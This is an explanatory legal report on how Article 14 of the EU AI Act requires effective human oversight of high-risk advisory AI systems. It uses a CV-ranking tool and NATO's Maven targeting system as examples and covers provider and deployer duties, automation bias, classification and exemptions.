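# Meaningful human review of AI advice in companies and defence: Article 14 of the EU AI Act

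## Advisory AI systems and the law that governs them

An advisory AI system, also called a decision support system, gives a person information, a score or a recommendation, and the person takes the decision. Employers, banks, hospitals, public offices and armed forces use such systems. The main European Union law on them is the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the EU amended it in July 2026. Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee the AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Effective oversight is hard to judge in an advisory system because a person already takes the decision, so an organisation can believe it has oversight without having checked whether that person changes any outcomes.

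### From data to decision

Advisory AI systems work in much the same way in every field. The system takes in data about a case. A model compares the data with patterns it learned from earlier cases, or with criteria someone has set, and produces an output, such as a probability, a rank, a category or a few lines of text. An interface shows this output to a person, often with only part of the data behind it. The person then accepts, changes or ignores the output.

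Advice of this kind falls within the AI Act. Article 3 defines an AI system partly by its outputs, which include recommendations, predictions, content and decisions. The system must also infer these outputs from its input. Not all software does this, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), so some automated decision-making falls outside the Act.

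One of the European Commission's draft examples is a tool that ranks job applicants. It compares their CVs, skills, education and past placements, and sometimes data on their social and emotional competencies, with a job description or the employer's past hiring. It returns scores, a "top 5" list, or labels such as high fit and low fit. Recruiters use these to build a shortlist and can override them. The Commission nonetheless treats the scores as a primary input to the decision. It warns that the tool could rank women or people with disabilities low, or exclude them altogether.

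The military counterpart is a tool that fuses intelligence. It combines imagery, intercepted signals and reports from units into one picture, matching items that concern the same vehicle or building. It then proposes priorities, such as which site to watch next, which report an analyst should read first or which object to consider as a target, and an officer decides. NATO's version is Maven Smart System NATO. NCIA, the alliance's communications and information agency, credits it with better "intelligence fusion and targeting", better planning and faster decisions, though this is the buyer's description of the system's purpose and not a measurement of its performance. According to the Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability*, NATO's accreditation board has cleared the system for the alliance's classified network, and the colonel who directs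 the programme takes this to cover missions as well as exercises.

The two tools have the same structure, but their users work in different conditions. A recruiter can reopen a file the next morning, and a rejected applicant can complain. An officer may have only minutes to make an irreversible decision while an opponent is trying to fool the sensors.

### Where the human stands

A person can oversee an AI system from one of three positions. Someone *in the loop* approves each output before it takes effect, as when a recruiter signs off every shortlist or an analyst confirms every proposed target. Someone *on the loop* watches the system run and can step in, as when a recruiter can stop any of the rejections a tool sends automatically each evening, or a watch officer can countermand a tool when it redirects a drone. Someone *in command* sets the system's goals and limits and reviews aggregate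 results. A head of personnel does this by deciding which vacancies the tool may handle and checking rejection rates by sex every quarter. A commander does it by defining what counts as a priority and reviewing a week's results.

The phrase "humans in the loop" is used loosely. Wagner, Kuebler and Zalnieriute, in *Humans in the loop*, apply it to any process that builds human oversight, intervention and collaboration into automated decision-making. That would include someone who monitors the system as well as someone who approves its outputs, so it is safer to ask what the person does with each output.

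An advisory system cannot act without a human decision-maker, but its output can still determine what happens in cases that no human has looked at. If four hundred people apply for a job and the recruiter opens only the five files at the top of the system's ranking, the ranking has in effect decided the outcome for the other 395. The European Commission describes a similar case, in which an employer uses a background-check tool to sort applicants by risk. In high-volume hiring, the employer may exclude people flagged as high risk before any caseworker reads their file, although human review is formally part of the process.

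No single position is right for every system. The EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2026), advises organisations to fit oversight to the context and level of risk, with formal and fail-safe procedures where the risk to people is high and lighter ones where it is low. Organisations can also combine the three positions. An employer whose recruiters approve each shortlist may still need someone to check the totals, because a pattern of bias across a thousand shortlists cannot be seen in any one of them.

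Automation bias is the tendency to rely, or over-rely, on a machine's output. Article 14 mentions it by name, particularly for systems that supply information or recommendations for human decisions.

### How the AI Act sorts systems by risk

The Act regulates uses of AI according to the harm they could do. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview sets out four levels of risk. The highest level covers nine prohibited practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces, so a ranking tool that read applicants' moods from their faces might be unlawful regardless of its human oversight. High-risk systems are next and carry the heaviest duties, including those in Article 14. Systems at the third level have only transparency duties; chatbot users, for example, must know that they are dealing with a machine. The fourth level covers all other systems, which carry minimal or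 no risk, and National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* places most AI there.

The Act permits a high-risk system only if it meets a set of requirements, both before it reaches the market and while people use it. Article 6 sets out two ways a system can be classed as high-risk.

One way an AI system can be classed as high-risk is through product safety law. This applies if the system is a product covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and those laws require a third party to assess the product before sale. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives medical devices, toys and lifts as examples. Software that suggests a diagnosis to a doctor can be high-risk this way if it is a medical device that needs third-party assessment.

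The amendment of July 2026 narrowed this route. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, specifies that a component has a safety function when its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of persons or property. Its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs, exclude functions that only assist the user or improve performance. This seems to exempt many advisory features in products, but the definition still covers any component whose failure endangers people or property, so a manufacturer cannot settle the matter by calling a feature "user assistance". The Omnibus also moved machinery into a separate part of Annex I, and the Commission must write requirements matching those of the AI Act into the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.

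The other route is Annex III, a list of uses in eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
- employment and the management of workers
- essential private and public services, including credit scoring
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- justice and democratic processes

The list is exhaustive, so only the uses spelled out under each heading count, although the Commission can amend it under set conditions. It includes ranking job applicants, in point 4(a), but not checking job advertisements for discriminatory wording, even though both are part of hiring. A provider can claim an exemption for some listed systems that do not materially influence decisions. However, the European Commission states in its draft guidelines that having a human at the end of the process does not by itself take a listed use out of the class, because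 a person's involvement cannot change what the system is for. These questions do not arise for most military systems, because the Act excludes AI that serves exclusively military purposes.

### Providers, deployers and intended purpose

The Act places most of its duties on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name or trademark, whether for payment or free of charge. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority in the course of its work. A software company that sells a tool for ranking job applicants is a provider, and a supermarket chain that uses the tool to hire is a deployer. A company that builds such a tool for its own personnel department is both.

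Human oversight depends on both the provider and the deployer, and poor choices by either can undermine the other's work. The provider decides what the screen shows, whether it includes reasons for a score, and how many clicks it takes to overrule that score. The deployer decides who reviews the scores, how much training they get, and how many files they have to clear in a day.

A deployer can also become a provider. The European Commission's draft guidelines list three ways this happens under Article 25 of the Act: an organisation puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. Companies could easily do the last of these unintentionally. A personnel department that writes instructions for a general-purpose assistant to score CVs, then uses it to rank applicants, may have taken on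 a provider's duties without having developed anything in the usual sense. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

Whether a use counts as high-risk depends on the system's intended purpose, which Article 3 defines as the use the provider intends, including its context and conditions, as the provider states it in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The provider's description therefore determines the system's classification before any customer uses it. The Act separately defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from ordinary human behaviour.

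This gives providers a reason to sell a tool to recruiters while prohibiting its use for recruitment in the terms of service. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission says such a disclaimer is not enough if the provider's examples, product positioning or overall presentation promote the excluded use. If a provider presents a system as good for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of its intended purpose, particularly if they are feasible and foreseeable. That reading is open to challenge because it brings foreseeability into a definition based on the provider's intent, when the Act already has a separate concept for foreseeable use outside that purpose. The guidelines are not binding, and the Court of Justice of the European Union has the final say.

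### When the duties begin

Article 14 and the other high-risk requirements were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses and from 2 August 2027 for Annex I products. The Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I. The European Union said it delayed them mainly because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up supervisory authorities.

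A provider that follows a harmonised standard, meaning one that the EU has officially recognised, is presumed to comply with the law. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, which its research service updated in October 2026, lists only one harmonised standard so far, on quality management, with the rest still in development. A provider designing an oversight screen today therefore has no harmonised standard on human oversight to follow. Legal 500 stresses that legislators chose fixed dates that do not depend on when standards arrive, so the provider cannot count on another delay.

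A provider that has lawfully placed one unit of a given type and model on the market before the relevant date may keep selling that model without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as its design does not change significantly. A ranking tool that first goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore stay outside Article 14 for years in private companies. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. How long a system stays exempt will depend largely on how much the vendor can retrain or update it before its design counts as significantly changed.

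Article 14 has not yet been enforced. Enforcement of the Act began in August 2026, but it covers only general-purpose models, prohibited practices, transparency and AI literacy, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. No authority can yet fine a company for breaching Article 14, so no court has reviewed such a fine. Germany has already named its Federal Network Agency as the central supervisor, according to Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026), which in mid-November still described the Commission's classification guidelines as a draft. Those guidelines cover only which systems are high-risk, and the Commission has promised others on how to meet the requirements.

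Providers and deployers of AI systems in any risk class must already take measures to support the AI literacy of staff who work with these systems, including those who review AI advice. The Omnibus softened even this duty, and the European Union now states expressly that nobody has to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level of literacy.

### "Effective" and "meaningful"

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that they can be ["effectively overseen"|S4] by natural persons while in use. It does not use the word "meaningful", which is what people who discuss human review of AI usually ask for it to be.

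The term "meaningful" comes from two sources outside the AI Act, data protection law and the debate on autonomous weapons. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's general law on personal data, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. An organisation might try to avoid this restriction by having an employee approve the results without reviewing them. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, by the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), quotes 2018 guidelines that rule this out. Under the guidelines, oversight has to be meaningful, and a decision still counts as solely automated if someone routinely applies automatically generated profiles without any actual influence on the result. In the debate on autonomous weapons, campaigners and governments have argued for over a decade about "meaningful human control" over the use of force.

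Under Article 14, an authority will ask whether the provider built and delivered the ranking tool so that a competent person could catch its mistakes. Under the GDPR, it will ask whether the recruiter had any real influence on what happened to a particular applicant. If a department approves every list from a well-designed tool unread, the provider's design may satisfy Article 14 while the employer breaches data protection law. The employer can also comply with the GDPR while the tool falls short of Article 14, for example when a conscientious recruiter reads every file in full because the tool's scores are impossible to interpret.

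## What Article 14 requires when a system only advises

Article 14 applies to every high-risk system, whether it acts by itself or only advises. Its first paragraph sets out the general duty to make effective oversight possible, including through the human-machine interface. The other four paragraphs cover the aim of oversight, how much a system needs, what overseers must be able to do, and a special rule for systems that identify people from biometric data.

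Apart from that special rule, Article 14 requires the provider to make review possible but does not require anyone to review a particular output. Article 26 requires the deployer to put suitable people in charge of that review.

### The aim and extent of oversight

Under paragraph 2, oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. With a tool that ranks job applicants, the main risk is discrimination against people who miss the shortlist. A recruiter who interviews the top five and finds them all suitable has confirmed that the tool is useful to the employer, but has learned almost nothing about whether it discriminated against the other applicants.

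Article 14(2) covers reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as normal use. If the instructions tell recruiters to read every file, but the screen shows four hundred applicants in rank order, the provider can expect some recruiters to stop after the first page and would find it hard to argue later that this was unforeseeable.

Under the same paragraph, oversight matters most where risks persist after the provider has applied the Act's other requirements, such as those on risk management, data and accuracy. Those requirements apply regardless of human oversight, so a provider that knows its training data put women at a disadvantage cannot leave the problem for recruiters to catch.

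Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to be commensurate with the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. The Act has no formula for weighing these factors, and an advisory tool's low autonomy does not by itself show that light oversight is enough. A hiring tool that only recommends can still affect thousands of applicants a year, in a department where one recruiter handles thirty vacancies.

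The provider can meet paragraph 3 in two ways, separately or together. It can build measures into the system where technically feasible, for example by hiding the score until the recruiter has noted a first impression of the file. It can also identify measures for the deployer to carry out, such as having a second recruiter reread a sample of rejected applications. In its non-binding guide to Article 14, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), gives a simpler reading in which the provider supplies measures and the deployer implements them. That reading drops the distinction between the two kinds of measure, which matters because measures built into the software work even if the deployer's staff never read the manual.

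The Digital Omnibus added Article 2(13), which lets the Commission limit specific requirements in Articles 9 to 15, including Article 14, for high-risk systems in the Annex I class (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The Commission can do this only if the product laws in Section A of that annex already give equivalent or higher protection and the overall level of protection does not fall. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify the systems and the limits. Software that suggests diagnoses might therefore end up with a reduced version of Article 14. The power does not cover the ranking tool, which is high-risk under Annex III.

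### Five abilities, applied to a ranking tool

Paragraph 4, which contains most of the detail, requires the provider to supply the system so that the people who oversee it "are enabled, as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things. The provider does not have to make sure that they do them, although how far the word "enabled" limits its duty is debatable.

#### Understanding and monitoring the system

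Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, including for anomalies and unexpected performance. For instance, a recruiter would need to know that a tool was trained on the employer's past hires, few of whom had foreign qualifications, and that it scores applicants with such qualifications unreliably.

Monitoring also requires aggregate figures. If shortlists for warehouse jobs stop including anyone over fifty after an update, a recruiter who handles only three of those vacancies will probably put it down to chance. The provider therefore has to build a screen or report that covers all the vacancies.

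#### Remaining aware of automation bias

Article 14 covers systems that only advise, as well as those that act on their own. Under Article 14(4)(b), overseers must be able to remain aware of automation bias, particularly where the system provides "information or recommendations for decisions to be taken by natural persons".

The duty is weak because it covers awareness of the bias and does not mention reducing it. A provider could try to comply by adding a line of grey text under each score that reminds recruiters to use their own judgement.

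AESIA recommends a more demanding test, which it calls a forced error mode. The provider builds in a function that produces wrong outputs on purpose, and the deployer uses it before launch and in training to see whether staff notice. In one of the guide's running examples, an advisory system proposes how much aid a family should receive. In forced error mode, it proposes an amount that does not fit the family's income and needs, and the official has to spot the error, mark it as wrong and enter the right range. A ranking tool could do the same by giving a well-qualified applicant a very low score.

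AESIA restricts the function to test environments because a deliberate error in live use could lead to a real mistake. This is sensible, but staff who know they are being tested may check more carefully than they do in normal work. The guide also sets no pass mark, so a deployer whose recruiters miss half the planted errors has to decide for itself whether that is acceptable.

#### Interpreting the output

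Overseers must be able to interpret the output correctly, taking into account the tools and methods available. If the screen shows "82", a recruiter needs to know whether this is an estimated chance of doing well in the job, a measure of similarity to the job description or a position relative to the other applicants, because each would justify quite different decisions. The recruiter also needs to know whether the gap between 82 and 79 is meaningful, since a ranked list makes any gap look like a reason to prefer one person.

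AESIA's suggestions include using wording that suits each kind of user and giving counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have changed the result. Its aid system should be able to show a family why it refused their application and what conditions would have led it to accept. For the ranking tool, a counterfactual might show that an applicant would have reached the top five with one more year of experience. That would help a recruiter who knows that the applicant spent the missing year on parental leave.

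#### Disregarding, overriding and reversing

Overseers must be able to decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. A recruiter might decide not to use the tool in a search for a finance director because the company has only ever hired two. Overriding could mean moving the applicant ranked 212th onto the shortlist, and reversing could mean reopening an application after a rejection has gone out.

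An advisory system's design can undermine this requirement even though the recruiter makes the decision. If the interface hides candidates who score below a cut-off, the recruiter cannot override their scores. If overruling a score takes a written justification and accepting it takes one click, busy recruiters will accept more scores than they otherwise would.

AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, usually recommends that a person validate each action in high-risk uses, even when there are many. It advises against relying on someone who intervenes only afterwards, because the effect on a person's rights may be difficult to undo. Article 14 contains no such general rule. An employer with four hundred applicants per vacancy would find AESIA's recommendation expensive to follow, and it is unclear whether "each action" includes every low score or only the shortlist the tool proposes.

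#### Stopping a system that only recommends

Last, overseers must be able to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it through a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. This seems to fit a machine better than a system that only advises. A robot arm is usually safe once it stops moving, but a ranking tool only produces advice, which a recruiter can ignore at any time.

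The requirement is still useful because a bad ranking keeps influencing decisions until somebody withdraws it. Suppose a personnel department discovers that an update has begun to mark down applicants with career breaks. It would not be enough for one recruiter to ignore the scores. To stop the tool, someone with authority over all open vacancies would need to be able to quickly switch off scoring for them, remove existing scores from recruiters' screens and flag the shortlists already based on those scores.

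The safe state would then be an unranked list of applicants and enough people to read it. AESIA recommends a mechanism for immediate deactivation whatever the system's level of autonomy, and mentions a business continuity plan for restoring the process that the system supports. For an advisory tool, the plan may be harder to provide than the deactivation mechanism. A department that cut its recruiting staff when it bought the software may not have enough people to review applications without it.

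### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14 prescribes a specific procedure for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification. These systems identify people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing a face or another feature with a reference database. Their output is often advice, a proposed match that a guard or an officer acts on.

Under paragraph 5, the deployer may not act or make a decision based on such a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The Act does not define "separately", but a second reviewer who sees a colleague's "yes" before looking at the images adds little. Article 12 supports this check with a logging rule. According to the summary in The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.12*, logs for these systems must cover the period of each use,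 the database searched, the input data that led to a match and the people involved in verifying it.

The two-person requirement has a wide exception. It does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Police forces and border agencies are the most obvious users of the technology, so how often the rule applies in practice will depend heavily on national law. Even where a country drops the second reviewer, Article 26(10) prohibits law enforcement authorities from taking a decision with adverse legal effects on a person based solely on the output of "post-remote" identification, which is identification not done in real time, such as a search through recorded footage.

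No comparable requirement applies to the ranking tool, so one recruiter is enough under Article 14 if they can do the five things in paragraph 4.

### The duties around Article 14

A recruiter needs information from the provider to oversee the tool, and an authority needs records to check that oversight. Several other articles cover this information and record-keeping.

Article 13 covers what the provider must tell the deployer. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the instructions for use must describe the oversight measures, including the technical measures that help deployers interpret outputs. They must also give the system's intended purpose, its expected accuracy and the metrics used to measure it, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect accuracy or create risks. They must cover performance for specific groups of people only "when appropriate".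 It is hard to see when this would not be appropriate for a hiring tool, but a reluctant vendor could use the qualification to argue for leaving the information out.

Article 11 requires technical documentation showing authorities and assessment bodies that the system meets the high-risk requirements, including Article 14. Annex IV lists the minimum contents, among them an assessment of the oversight measures the system needs. The provider must also complete a conformity assessment before the system reaches the market, and Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) warns that the documentation will be harder to compile after development is finished. For example, a provider that never recorded why it chose a cut-off or a screen layout for oversight will struggle to reconstruct the reasons two years later.

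Under Article 12, a high-risk system must technically allow the automatic recording of events over its lifetime, as the European Commission's *Article 12* page explains. RGPD's *Article 12* specifies that these events must be relevant for identifying risks and substantial modifications, for the provider's monitoring after sale, and for the deployer's monitoring in use. Whoever controls the logs must keep them. Article 19, which Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* lists among provider duties, covers logs under the provider's control, as when a vendor hosts the ranking tool on its own servers. Article 26 covers logs under the employer's control and sets a minimum of six months unless other law provides otherwise. The period must also suit the system's purpose, so an employer that could face a discrimination claim after a year has reason to keep the logs longer, within the limits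 of data protection law.

These logs may reveal little about the quality of a review. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, argues that current logging focuses on system events such as inputs, outputs, timestamps and errors. It argues that many serious failures come from breakdowns between people and the system, for example when it is unclear who is responsible for what or how someone exercised oversight. AESIA's guide partly addresses this by recommending that the system record both the action it proposed and the one the responsible person finally took. An employer could then count how often recruiters depart from the ranking, but still could not tell whether a recruiter who accepted a score had opened the CV first.

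#### What the deployer has to do

The deployer's main duties are in Article 26. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the deployer must use the system according to its instructions and assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support". Authority is the easiest of these to grant on paper and then take away in practice. A junior recruiter may have the right to overrule the ranking but be discouraged from doing so by a manager who asks for an explanation each time.

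Deployers must also monitor how the system operates. If they have reason to think that using it according to the instructions may present a risk as the Act defines it, they must inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay, and suspend use. This duty is a legal trigger for the stop procedure. Before using a high-risk system at the workplace, employers must tell workers' representatives and affected workers.

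Article 26(11) also requires deployers of Annex III systems that make decisions about people, or help make them, to tell those people that the system is being used. An employer must therefore tell applicants about the tool even if it only helps recruiters.

Article 27 requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they start using a system, and the assessment has to describe how they will implement human oversight. Taylor Wessing lists this among the deployer duties for most Annex III systems. It applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and deployers of certain credit-scoring and insurance systems. A city council that uses software to rank applicants for office jobs would have to write an assessment, while a supermarket chain using the same software for its own office jobs generally would not.

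Article 86 lets a person ask the deployer to explain a decision after it is made. The deployer must have based the decision on an Annex III system's output, the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right does not cover systems for critical infrastructure, and it applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. The explanation must be "clear and meaningful" and cover the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. An employer will have trouble explaining the system's role to a rejected applicant if it cannot say whether anyone looked beyond the score.

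### Who has to reduce automation bias

The Act thus divides oversight between provider and deployer, but Article 14(4)(b) assigns automation bias to the provider alone. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that this allocation does not match the causes of the bias. Psychological research suggests that over-reliance depends on the provider's design, but also on workload, training, the working environment and whether reviewers have to answer for their decisions, all of which the deployer controls. A recruiter who has to review ninety files by five o'clock may follow the system's ranking however well the provider designed the interface.

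They also predict that providers will treat the duty as a simple notification requirement and put a warning in the manual. They think this reading is wrong because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, and nobody can know whether an awareness measure is effective without assessing its results. The argument is persuasive, but it uses the general wording of paragraph 1 to strengthen the more specific and milder wording of paragraph 4. A provider's lawyer would answer that lawmakers could have required providers to reduce automation bias but chose to require awareness of it.

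Pushing harder against automation bias can also do harm. A provider that fears liability could design its tool to make recruiters doubt its outputs, so that they overrule good advice along with bad. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that these errors would harm the deployer and the people whose rights a wrong correction violates. Automation bias is the only cognitive bias the Act mentions, although people sometimes distrust an algorithm even when it is more accurate than a human.

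Article 26 narrows the gap between provider and deployer. It never mentions automation bias, but Laux and Ruschemeier think it plausible to read its phrase "competence, training, and authority" together with Article 14. Deployers would then have to make overseers aware of the bias to the extent that the deployers control its causes. Awareness training fits easily under that phrase, but workload fits less well and would probably have to come under "necessary support".

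The instructions for use also bind the deployer, who must follow them, and Article 13 requires the instructions to contain the oversight measures. If a vendor specifies that each recruiter should assess no more than forty applications a day, an employer that assigns ninety is arguably in breach of Article 26(1). The employer could reply that Article 26(3) preserves its freedom to organise its own resources and activities. But that freedom is "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider", which suggests that the employer may choose how to carry out the measures, not whether to. Vendors have a commercial reason not to set a strict daily limit, however, because it makes their product more expensive to use than a competitor's, and nothing in Article 26 obliges them to set one.

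The imbalance that Laux and Ruschemeier describe is real, but its size depends a good deal on what providers put in their instructions. If they write little, the deployer's duty to reduce automation bias depends on reading a few general words broadly.

#### Proving a breach

Enforcement would be difficult even with clearer duties. Awareness is a state of mind, and a single bad decision rarely proves automation bias, since an attentive recruiter can also be wrong. Researchers normally detect the bias through experiments covering many decisions. Laux and Ruschemeier think that re-enacting a department's review process this way would usually cost too much, and that authorities and courts will have to rely on expert testimony. An expert could examine what the provider told overseers about the bias, or check timestamps for decisions made too quickly.

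It can also be unclear what the right decision would have been. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring tool whose provider treats selection as fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Ten women and ten men apply, and three women and four men get interviews. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the tool fails the provider's test. But the groups are so small that one more invitation to a woman would make the rates equal, so the deployer may reasonably conclude that the process was fair.

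The overseer is also not bound by the provider's threshold, because Article 14 protects fundamental rights, and EU discrimination law has relied more on context than on fixed ratios. A recruiter who accepts the list may therefore have over-relied on the tool, or may have reached a defensible view after thinking about it. Because the outcome looks the same in both cases, records of how the recruiter reached it are very important.

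### Standards and guidelines still in preparation

Laux and Ruschemeier mainly propose that the harmonised standards refer to the current state of research on how people interact with AI, not only on automation bias. Providers, and ideally deployers, would then have to keep up with the evidence. Laux and Ruschemeier regard testing each oversight arrangement for automation bias as a possible gold standard, but doubt that lawmakers or standards bodies will want to impose the cost for every high-risk system.

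The standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, is now a draft. AESIA's guide of December 2025 referred to a single document covering logging, transparency and human oversight. By July 2026, when Luxembourg's standards portal, Portail Qualité, published *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), the European committee was preparing a separate part for each subject. The German standards institute, DIN, published the oversight part, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), on 7 August and took comments until 7 October.

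The draft already goes beyond the wording of Article 14(4)(b) because it has a clause on testing for automation bias as well as one on awareness of it. The table of contents published by DIN also lists separate clauses on disregarding, overriding and reversing an output and on moving the system to a safe state. Other clauses cover overload, the conditions for leaving measures to the deployer, and limits on the residual risk when measures are left to the deployer. For remote biometric identification, the draft covers the independence of reviewers and technical means of preventing unreviewed matches.

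The standard is mainly for providers. BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* gives its primary audience as organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. Such a standard can improve the ranking tool and its manual, but it is poorly suited to limiting how many files an employer gives each recruiter.

To speed up their work, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced an exceptional measure in October 2025 that lets them skip the formal vote on a standard after a positive public enquiry and leave the comments they received for the next version. If they do this with the oversight standard, the first edition could contain problems that reviewers have already pointed out. Even after publication, providers would not have legal certainty until a reference to the standard appears in the EU's Official Journal, which is when the presumption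 of conformity arises.

The Commission's promised guidance on meeting the high-risk requirements is further behind. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) give no date beyond "in the future", and the guidance had not been published by early December 2026. For now, AESIA's guide is one of the few from a supervisory authority that go through Article 14 clause by clause. The guide lists 32 documents for providers and deployers to prepare, including a manual for the forced error mode, an explanation of the chosen level of autonomy and a description of how to interrupt the system. AESIA wrote it before the Omnibus became law and intends to revise it, so some of the list will probably change before December 2027.

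## When an advisory system counts as high-risk

Articles 14 and 26 apply only to high-risk systems, so the provider of an advisory tool has a reason to argue that its tool is not high-risk. The European Commission rejects the simplest argument, that a person makes the decision, in the draft classification guidelines it published on 19 May 2026. DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) calls the draft the clearest indication so far of how the Commission and national authorities may apply the high-risk rules.

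Annex III applies to a system only if its intended purpose includes one of the listed uses. A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. A listed system that does not profile people is also high-risk unless the provider shows that it meets one of four conditions in Article 6(3).

### Why a human decision-maker makes no difference

In paragraph 70 of the draft, the European Commission treats intended purpose as the only test of whether a system falls under Annex III. A person's involvement cannot change a system's intended purpose, so it does not affect the classification. The Act requires human oversight for systems that are already classified as high-risk.

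A human sign-off does not by itself take an advisory system out of the high-risk class. If a recruiter's signature exempted a ranking tool, the exemption would rely on the recruiter's review while removing the provider's duty to make sure that the recruiter can understand, question and overrule the ranking. Much of Annex III would also apply to almost nothing, because every advisory system has a human decision-maker by definition.

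The wording of the list also covers systems that only advise. Point 4(a) covers systems that "evaluate candidates", and a tool evaluates a candidate whether or not anyone follows its evaluation. The European Commission adds that the evaluation need not determine who gets the job, as long as it appreciably influences the process. Point 4(b), on managing workers, refers to systems used "to make decisions", which the Commission reads to include cases where a manager formally decides but relies significantly on the system's output.

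Under paragraph 71, the only role of human involvement is that it can help to show what task the system performs, and so whether one of the four exemptions applies. For example, if a manager finishes an evaluation before a tool edits the prose, the order of events shows that the tool only improves completed work. A rule that the manager must approve an evaluation produced by the tool does not show this. According to the European Commission, a provider cannot obtain an exemption simply by adding a requirement for human involvement.

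Some lawyers read the draft as making high-risk status depend on a system's effect in practice. Legal 500 says the key consideration in personnel matters is the system's actual influence on decisions, and DLA Piper says the test is the system's impact in the specific deployment "rather than the system's stated purpose". Several of the European Commission's examples support this reading. In one, a ride-hailing platform has formal human oversight of drivers' pay, but in practice the algorithm alone sets pay and appeals rarely change anything.

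This is hard to reconcile with paragraph 70, and with the provider's duty to classify a system before anyone uses it. A provider cannot know in advance how closely a customer's recruiters will follow the scores. The two readings are most compatible if the way customers use a system counts as evidence of its purpose. A provider that designs a tool for sorting thousands of applications can expect customers to rely on it, whatever instructions it gives them about independent judgement.

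### Material influence

Article 6(3) exempts certain systems because they pose no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". Under Recital 53, a system does not materially influence a decision if it has no impact on the substance, and thereby the outcome, of decision-making, whether human or automated.

The substance of a decision is what the decision-maker weighs: the facts, the criteria and how well the case meets them. A suitability score gives a recruiter a reason to prefer one applicant to another, whereas a tool that books interviews only affects when the recruiter meets them. The score can affect the substance even when the recruiter chooses someone else, because the recruiter still had to decide how much it should count.

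The Act sets no numerical threshold, and the European Commission refers variously to systems that "appreciably" influence a process, systems that "meaningfully" affect it and systems on which people "significantly" rely. Drawing on the draft, DLA Piper suggests that a system is more likely to be high-risk if it produces an output for each individual, contributes to a substantive decision and operates within the same decision context, such as recruitment. The firm still expects difficulty with tools that are sold as support but drive outcomes once an employer uses them at scale or for early filtering.

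The European Commission regards the four conditions as exhaustive, so lack of material influence does not exempt a system on its own. The Commission allows no separate assessment of whether a system is risky, and it uses material influence to interpret the four conditions narrowly. Even if a vendor had data showing that recruiters overrule half of its tool's recommendations, the tool would still have to meet one of the conditions to be exempt.

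### The four exemptions

If a system meets any one of the exemption conditions, the provider may treat it as not high-risk, even though some risks might remain. The high-risk duties then no longer apply to the provider or the deployer, but the provider must still document its assessment and register the system. The exemptions cover only Annex III uses, so diagnostic software that is high-risk under the product safety laws in Annex I does not qualify.

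#### Narrow procedural tasks

Article 6(3)(a) covers systems that perform a narrow procedural task. Recital 53 mentions turning unstructured data into structured data, sorting incoming documents into categories and detecting duplicates. The European Commission gives the further examples of a system that sorts school applications by the grade the pupil is applying for, and one that detects incomplete forms so that an office can return them.

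The exemption covers only some kinds of sorting. In another of the draft's examples, an immigration office uses a system to scan visa files, make the text searchable and put each item in a fixed folder, such as "identity documents" or "travel itinerary". This system can qualify, but it would stop qualifying if it hid documents, suggested next steps or labelled items "useful" and "less useful", because an official who reads the "useful" items first has already received advice about the case.

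A single feature can determine whether a product is high-risk. The European Commission would exempt a system that turns a recruiter's list of tasks and qualifications into a job description. If the system works out the qualifications itself from a general description of the post, it becomes high-risk, because those qualifications help determine who can get the job.

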